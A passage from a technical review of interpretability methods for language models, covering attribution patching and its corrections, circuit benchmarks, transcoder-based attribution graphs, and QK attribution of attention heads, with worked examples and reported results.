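Here $a_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient with respect to that weight. If every position with substantial weight has the same $g$, the differences are zero and the sum is close to zero.

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) flattens the softmax during the backward pass by dividing the attention scores by 2. If the third position in the example had a weight of 0.01, flattening would raise it to about 0.07, so its different value would affect the gradient more. GIM also holds normalisation divisors fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, which avoids double counting. These changes affect only the backward pass, so GIM takes about as much compute as attribution patching.

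GIM's circuits scored more than a third higher than EAP-IG's on a benchmark discussed below, but flattening the softmax may account for little of this. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, Edin and colleagues ranked the tokens of BoolQ questions and measured the effect of removing the top ones. The full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without flattening, 0.45 without halving, and 0.36 without fixed divisors. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that estimating a joint effect is appropriate only if the replacement would change all the interacting attention scores.

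### Relevance instead of gradients

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Like CP-LRP, the method holds attention weights and normalisation divisors constant. It also treats each activation function as multiplication by a fixed number and splits relevance equally between factors that the model multiplies together. RelP still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

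On 100 pairs of prompts for the Mary and John task, RelP's estimates for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better in the seven other models tested, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Its rule for attention may limit it elsewhere, because the rule gives a component no credit for changing where a later head attends. The inhibition heads in this task work by making such changes.

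### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute the missing second-order term directly. With $\delta = c' - c$, their estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} \;=\; \delta \cdot \nabla M \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. A second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP), without computing the whole matrix.

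For $M(a) = a^2$ the corrected estimate is exact, but for other functions it can leave an error. If $M(a) = a^3$ and $a$ changes from 1 to 3, the true effect is 26, the first-order estimate is 6 and the corrected estimate is 18. Applying the corrected estimate in two steps, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, gives 6 + 18 = 24, which reduces the error from 8 to 2. In general, the bound on this error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps.

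Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, so inspecting the patched neuron alone isn't enough to predict it. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the final output score with a simpler measure, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, in three families of models. The output score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Corrections based on the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

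The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual prompts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
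| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual prompts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |

Five steps removed most of the error on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, but little of it on factual prompts. In Pythia-410M the replacement changed the activations so much that a single step made the estimate worse, and five steps reduced the error only slightly.

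Compute is a bigger obstacle. Each head has its own $\delta$, so the one-step correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt. On 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, it took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with an estimated 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients applied to each head. But exact patching takes only one forward pass per head, so correcting every head would seem to take more compute than measuring every effect directly.

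Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the heads whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate. In GPT-2, a duplicate-token head in layer 4 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio of second-order to first-order terms was 1.32, well above their threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it to 12th. But computing this ratio requires the second-order term, so selecting heads this way should save time only if those heads then get a multi-step correction or an exact measurement.

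### Learning from a few exact measurements

In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) proposed a cheaper approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They had found that the errors for different components on the same prompt often have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, works as follows:

1. Estimate every effect with attribution patching, and sort the components into eight groups by the size of the estimate.
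2. Measure a small sample from each group exactly, and find the median error.
3. Use the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error to the estimates of all components not yet measured.

Guided-AP took 1.3 to 2.1 seconds per layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma 2 9B, using 256 exact measurements per layer. Its average error was 17% to 26% lower than the error from spending the same time measuring more of the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, it was 14% to 18% lower. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma, so the correction mainly improves the estimates of smaller effects.

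The sample has to include ordinary components. When the researchers instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine tests.

Errors in estimating a component's effect also tend to recur on different prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues used earlier prompts to learn the average error for each attention head, then corrected the head's estimated average effect over new prompts without further measurements. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on the Mary and John task in Qwen2.5 7B. They project that where the correction helps, it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the initial measurements, so it mainly suits large studies.

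### Learned masks

Another approach trains a mask that keeps some components and replaces the rest with their values from a contrasting prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the mask so the model still gives the right answer while keeping as few components as possible. Because training changes many components together, the mask can account for combinations that separate estimates miss. But older methods require a separate mask for each circuit size, and their training is often unstable.

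Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one score $s_i$ per component that works for all sizes. Each training step picks a random budget $k$ and computes

$$\alpha_i \;=\; \sigma(s_i + b_k), \qquad \text{with } b_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then outputs $\alpha_i$ times its own value plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its value from the contrasting prompt. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each component's weight rises with the budget, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones, like Russian dolls.

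If training stopped after one step, the scores would on average match a form of integrated gradients. Further steps can correct errors that come from relying on a single set of gradients. Arora and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps on one set of tasks, which takes far more computation than attribution patching on a single prompt. The other mask methods they tested needed about 50 times as much computation as theirs when trained for a range of circuit sizes. Their method produces one ranking for a whole task, so it doesn't explain individual predictions.

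### Comparisons on common tasks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced in *MIB*, tests circuits on the Mary and John task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. For each method it builds circuits of different sizes, replaces everything outside them with values from a contrasting prompt, and computes how much of the model's logit difference remains. The main score is the area under the curve of this fraction against circuit size. A circuit that matched the whole model at every size would score 1. Edin and colleagues report these scores:

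| Method | Average over tasks and models | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, averaged between inputs | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 |
| Exact patching of each edge | not run on all tasks | 2.30 | 1.21 |

On Qwen, exact patching scored lower than two methods that only estimate its results. The benchmark keeps many edges and removes many others at once, so knowing what each edge does alone isn't enough to choose the best set. This also explains why GIM does so well here even though Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching for individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks.

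A score above 1 means that the circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer, usually because they leave out components that work against that answer. Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, but it has an advantage because it trains on the logit difference, which the benchmark also measures. On a second score, which measures how closely a circuit matches the model, GIM was about level with EAP-IG.

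Arora and colleagues note that the main score has no upper limit and mostly reflects large circuits. Half the area comes from circuits with at least half of all components, which is why even a random order scores about 0.25. They propose a measure that gives more weight to small circuits and counts how often a circuit still ranks the right answer higher. On this measure, their standard method beat integrated gradients for some component types and was slightly behind for others, so its lead on the benchmark overstates its advantage at finding small circuits. They also found that the methods' results differ mainly for MLP layers and much less for attention heads.

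### Circuits that vary with prompts and settings

Even within one task, different prompts can give different circuits. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each number, and ranked the edges of Gemma 2 2B separately for each type. When he linked types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed roughly five groups, including one where the first number was longer and one where the second was. At a threshold of 0.4, all the types formed a single group, so the circuits evidently shared some edges.

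Some of this variation probably reflects real differences in how the model adds. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. A circuit averaged over all addition problems would hide these differences.

Circuits also vary with the method used to find them. In Li and Subramani's experiments, two fast methods found largely different circuits for the same task. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 study that found EAP-IG's results unstable when the prompts or settings changed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions proved particularly effective in the benchmark's 2025 competition. Repeating a search with different prompts and methods can therefore improve a circuit and show which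 parts of it are uncertain.

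## Graphs of learned features

An MLP layer or attention head can have many unrelated functions, which is probably why circuits for different tasks overlap so much. Identifying the component therefore doesn't explain what it did on a particular prompt. Neurons are smaller units, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a vector with two entries must represent three concepts. The model could give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are equally far apart. The first entry then changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. If only the first concept is present, the vector's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the first concept. But if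 the first two concepts are present together, each comes out at half its strength. The scheme therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

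$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E\, x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$, where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second keeps most features inactive. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction. Researchers usually label a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly.

An autoencoder describes what a vector contains. A transcoder has the same form, but it imitates an MLP layer's computation by learning to produce the layer's output from its input.

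With autoencoders before and after an MLP, any path from an earlier feature to a later one runs through the MLP's neurons, whose response depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weight between an earlier feature and an active transcoder feature at the same position is the same for every prompt, because it is the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the transcoder feature reads.

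### Earlier graphs of features

Marks and colleagues developed sparse feature circuits, which consist of autoencoder features instead of attention heads or neurons. They scored the features with gradients and dropped those below a threshold. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that they applied the method to subject-verb agreement.

Ge and colleagues avoided the gradient approximation in GPT-2 small by using transcoders for the MLP layers and holding attention weights fixed. They used autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs. In one example, they traced a feature that is active inside square brackets through a text with nested brackets. An opening-bracket feature supplied 104% of that feature's activation after the outer bracket opened and 314% after the inner one closed. The share can exceed 100% because a closing-bracket feature contributes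 negatively. On average, about 84% of the opening-bracket feature's contribution came through one head in layer 1.

### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed a similar method for larger models. Each of their attribution graphs shows how the tokens of one prompt led, through features, to one output token.

They start by training a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

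$$\hat{y}^{\ell} \;=\; \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features that read layer $\ell'$. Putting these reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs gives the replacement model.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, which shortens the graph. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder combined into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may hide a process in which the original model strengthens a signal layer by layer.

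The researchers then correct the replacement model for a particular prompt by adding back the difference between each MLP's actual output and its reconstruction, and by holding attention weights and normalisation divisors at their observed values. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The added differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into later nodes but have no inputs or interpretation of their own.

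With these values fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the input to any later feature it reaches directly. The edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} \;=\; a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{dec,s}$ contains the vectors it writes, and $W_{enc,t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ carries a vector from the source's position to the target's through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but not through other features.

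Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and one head copies its output to a later position with an attention weight of 0.5. If the vector from the head's OV circuit has a dot product of 3 with the target feature's direction, the edge weight is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. If a second feature contributes −1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the target's total input is 2.5. The target's activation is 2.5 if that exceeds a learned threshold and zero otherwise. Edges show what the heads copied, but not why they attended to those positions.

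Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other over routes of any length is

$$B \;=\; A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots \;=\; (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Influence is calculated from absolute values, so a node whose positive and negative routes cancel can still rank highly.

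The researchers then group features by hand into supernodes based on their role in the prompt. For example, when the model completed an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped these features into one supernode because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym.

Finally, researchers test the graph on the original model. They change the activations of a group of features, often to a negative multiple of their observed values, and check whether later features and the output change as predicted.

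### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model assigned "Austin" a probability of 98%. It might have computed this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

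The graph contains both the route through Texas and the shortcut. Features for Dallas, helped by features for "state", activate features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas features alone would also fit Houston, and the capital features alone would also fit Sacramento, but together they favour Austin. They raise its logit directly and activate features that promote the word "Austin". The shortcut is an edge from the Dallas features straight to these "Austin" features.

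To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues set groups of features to −2 times their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas features suppressed the Texas features but left the general capital features mostly intact. The model's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital.

The researchers also inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated features for other places instead. They took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the rest from other prompts.

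| Features inserted in place of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The model named the right capital each time, which is strong evidence that it can use a representation of the state as an intermediate step. Places that aren't US states needed a larger multiplier, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into the circuit. The tests don't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. Setting the Texas features to −2 times their value pushes the model away from Texas, a stronger change than removing them, and the inserted features may overpower the shortcut.

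### How much of the model the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Without error nodes or frozen attention, the replacement model is a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded the easiest cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for this transcoder and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's 30-million-feature transcoder.

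Error nodes restore the exact output, but the explanation stops wherever a route reaches one. Two scores measure how much this matters. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. For one sentence about patent examiners, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence originated in error nodes. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same sentence. The replacement score is lower because losses build up along a route. If each node gets 80% of its input from tokens and features, two such steps leave 64%.

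Pruning removes more of the explanation. On another acronym prompt, pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The method can also fail on unusual text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

A graph with few error nodes can still be wrong, because a transcoder may produce the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. Attention weights were held fixed in both the graph and the experiment, which nearly guarantees that direct edges will match, so the experiment mainly tests whether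 effects continue through further features.

A broader test compared how the local replacement model and the original respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). But the models diverged considerably over later layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

The labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A label such as "say 'during'" is therefore broader than any single feature it describes. When they checked arithmetic features on every pair of two-digit numbers, they found that they had mislabelled several. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers ending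 in 6 and 9. Graphs also show only active features by default, so they omit features that affected the answer by being suppressed.

### Open tools and the case for neurons

Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computation to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version with 5 million features. Once trained, a transcoder can be used for any number of prompts.

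Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed for making the graphs. It works with pre-trained transcoders and lets users compute a graph, label it and change feature activations. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode used the interpretability website Neuronpedia to publish replications and extensions of the original work.

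Others have adapted the graphs to new purposes:

- *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) adds up the attributions between features at each pair of tokens. This gives a graph of how the question, the retrieved passages and the answer affect one another.
- *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only what differs between a base model and a reasoning model, for instance when the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders.
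- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a separate transcoder for each layer of Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text.
- *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to image generators and finds that attribution shifts from the text to the developing image during generation.

An experienced person still needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt, according to an estimate cited in the post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to label and group the features. The paper reports useful annotations, but it tests only one model's graphs, many of them for simple questions about capitals, like the Dallas prompt. The grouping step also doesn't use each feature's position or its connections to other features.

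A more basic criticism is that learned features may not be necessary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It builds graphs directly from neurons using RelP, the relevance method for estimating patching effects. It then compares the replacement scores of neurons and transcoders on 30 prompts, with the same number of active units per token for both. With 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

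Ameisen and colleagues had found that both cross-layer and ordinary transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on all their measures. The two studies used different models, and Ameisen and colleagues obtained their neuron baseline by setting activations below a threshold to zero, so the results don't directly contradict each other. A high replacement score doesn't show that people can interpret the neurons. But the newer result is a reason to compare a transcoder with the model's own neurons before training one, and Ameisen and colleagues also expected graphs of raw neurons to yield useful insights.

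## Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" to the prediction. This edge explains little, because the hard part is finding the right token to copy. Kamath and colleagues say this gap makes the graph useless on many prompts.

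UNPACK and layer-wise target propagation trace queries and keys, but they assign credit to heads and MLP layers. Kamath and colleagues instead look for the properties of the two positions that made the attention score high.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Before softmax, a head at position $i$ gives position $j$ the score

$$z_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; \hat{x}_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \hat{x}_j$$

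where $W_{QK}$ is the product of the query and key matrices and $d$ is the head's dimension. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. If we write both vectors as sums, the score therefore becomes a sum over pairs, with one part from each position.

Kamath and colleagues get these sums from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream:

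$$\hat{x}_i \;=\; \sum_m f_m^i\, v_m \;+\; b \;+\; e_i$$

Here $f_m^i$ is the activation of feature $m$ at position $i$, $v_m$ is the feature's direction, $b$ is a constant vector and $e_i$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Multiplying out gives the QK attribution:

$$z_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_m \sum_n f_m^i\, f_n^j \left(v_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_n\right) \;+\; \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } e$$

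The terms add up exactly to the score if the normalisation divisors are held at their observed values. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion separately for the query and the key, but leaves out normalisation.

In the Lyon example, suppose the position of "is" has one feature for Anna and another for a question about a city. The position of "Lyon" has features for "belongs to Anna" and "city name", while the position of "Oslo" has "belongs to Ben" and "city name". The scores might then split as follows:

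| Pair of features | Contribution at "Lyon" | Contribution at "Oslo" |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna" with the city's owner | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| "question about a city" with "city name" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total score | 4.0 | −0.5 |

The difference of 4.5 gives "Lyon" about 90 times as much attention as "Oslo". The second pair increases attention to both cities relative to other words, but only the first pair explains why "Lyon" gets more than "Oslo".

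Apart from differences in normalisation, a term with the constant $b$ on the key side adds the same amount to every position's score, which does not change the softmax output. A term with $b$ on the query side gives the head a preference for certain keys, whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues found several such preferences, including one for names.

Rotary position encodings complicate the formula because they make the matrix between query and key depend on the distance between the two positions, so the score reflects information that isn't in the residual stream. The expansion still works for a given pair of positions, but Kamath and colleagues left the effects of position for later work.

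### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of positions, so researchers first need to know which heads matter. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading, the amount that each head contributes to an edge between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer:

$$\text{loading}_h \;=\; f_s\, f_t \left(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\right) a_{ts}^{h}$$

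where $a_{ts}^h$ is the weight with which head $h$ at the target's position attends to the source's position. Suppose $f_s$ is 2 and $f_t$ is 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.6 and an OV term of 1.5 has a loading of 1.8. Another head with a weight of 0.9 and an OV term of 0.1 has a loading of only 0.18, so its attention pattern hardly matters for this edge.

The formula requires the two features to be one layer apart. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. If features are placed at every layer, each path along an edge passes through only one head, though several heads in the same layer can still contribute to the edge.

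Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to do this. They replaced attention layers with multi-token transcoders, added autoencoders for the attention outputs, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. They chose the third because the other two accumulated errors from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. Its disadvantage is that the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear. They come from gradients and may describe only the prompt at hand.

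### Aunt Sally and the banana

On the Aunt Sally prompt, QK attribution explains two steps. In the first, heads at "Sally" attend back to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title before a name" feature in the key. These heads add the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name to that token's position. In the second, heads at the last "Aunt" attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

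To test the second step, the researchers chose the 3–10% of heads with high loadings and changed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature only where it entered those heads' keys. Removing it made the model predict generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that the other heads normally compensate.

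Several matches can work in parallel, as in an example with a longer name. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and separately an aunt-name feature in the query matches one in the key. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other adds little to the attention score. A single label such as "induction head" would hide that the two matches are independent.

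The method also showed how the model finds the opposite of a word. In a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), a few heads turn features for "small" into features for "large". Their attention scores depend partly on an "opposite" feature in the query. Suppressing that feature made the model predict "petit" or its synonyms instead of "grand".

The model was given a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The original graph had an edge from the token "B" to the answer "B", but again did not show how the model chose. QK attribution found a "correct answer" feature on the key side that matched both the query's constant term and features active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers weakened this feature on option B's tokens, and in further runs also strengthened it on option A or C. The model's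 answer changed with the feature, as they expected. But they could not trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

The last case was a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together (concordance heads), and others do so when they don't (discordance heads). They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

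| Pair of features | Effect on the concordance heads' score | Effect on the discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" in the query, "banana" in the key | Raises it | Lowers it |
| "red" in the query, "banana" in the key | Lowers it | Raises it |

Each set of heads copies different information from "banana". The concordance heads produce a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", and the discordance heads produce one for statements that clash, which leads to "No".

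For the question about yellow, the researchers then changed only the input to these heads' queries, weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the model accepts a statement only if it passes several checks, but can reject it because of one clear mismatch.

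The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Here the query feature was for numbers separated by intervals of 5, so the model seems to check a property of the sum without first calculating it.

These interventions are good evidence for the mechanisms on the prompts tested. They don't show how common such mechanisms are, because Kamath and colleagues chose a few prompts as a first trial of the method.

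### The same heads on ordinary text

A head's role on one prompt may be a poor guide to its role on others. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows a head's attention across many texts and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They applied it mainly to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One head in an early layer had three unrelated behaviours. Earlier work had described it as measuring the width of a line of text, because it attends from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the parts of years, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776, and the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed three clusters, which supports the view that these behaviours are distinct.

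QK attribution matched the year's two halves as expected, but it did not reveal that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Luger and colleagues found this limit by trying different years in the same sentence. Explaining individual scores evidently doesn't give a rule for predicting new ones.

None of the texts that most strongly activated the head behind the multiple-choice answer were multiple-choice questions. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, which included sentiment labels and dialogues between two speakers, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant. They think the head probably has one general behaviour, but they haven't found a description of it precise enough to test.

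A third head attends to items that don't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in the same country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

The head's weights explain the result. The vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the query and key matrices transform them, the average is −0.47, while the average between a country and cities in other countries is close to zero. The head therefore reduces attention to a country's own cities rather than increasing attention to foreign ones.

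The pattern was harder to see on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. QK attribution showed that the strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia features at the position of "a". The later head was responding to those features, so the word "a" itself did not explain why the head attended there.

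Luger and colleagues tested this by changing the country. With "Ivory Coast", the attention weight on "a" was 0.87. It fell to 0.08 with "Zambia" and 0.10 with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital. Across the other 51 African countries the median was 0.27. A mismatch therefore raises the attention weight, but for most mismatched countries it was less than a third of Ivory Coast's, so something else must contribute.

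### Directions from the weights or from matched pairs

QK attribution depends on the autoencoder's features. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used only the head's weights and the vectors from the run. They split the query-key matrix by singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple terms:

$$z_{ij} \;\propto\; \sum_k \sigma_k \left(u_k \cdot x_i\right)\left(v_k \cdot x_j\right)$$

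Each term in the attention score matches one direction at the query's position with one direction at the key's position. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. Franco and Crovella discard the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms were 3, 1, 0.5, −0.6 and −0.9, they would keep only the 3, because the others cancel. On the Mary and John task, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. Having so few terms makes it easier to find the earlier heads that supplied their directions. But the rule discards every negative term, so it can't show what lowered a score. The remaining directions also have no labels.

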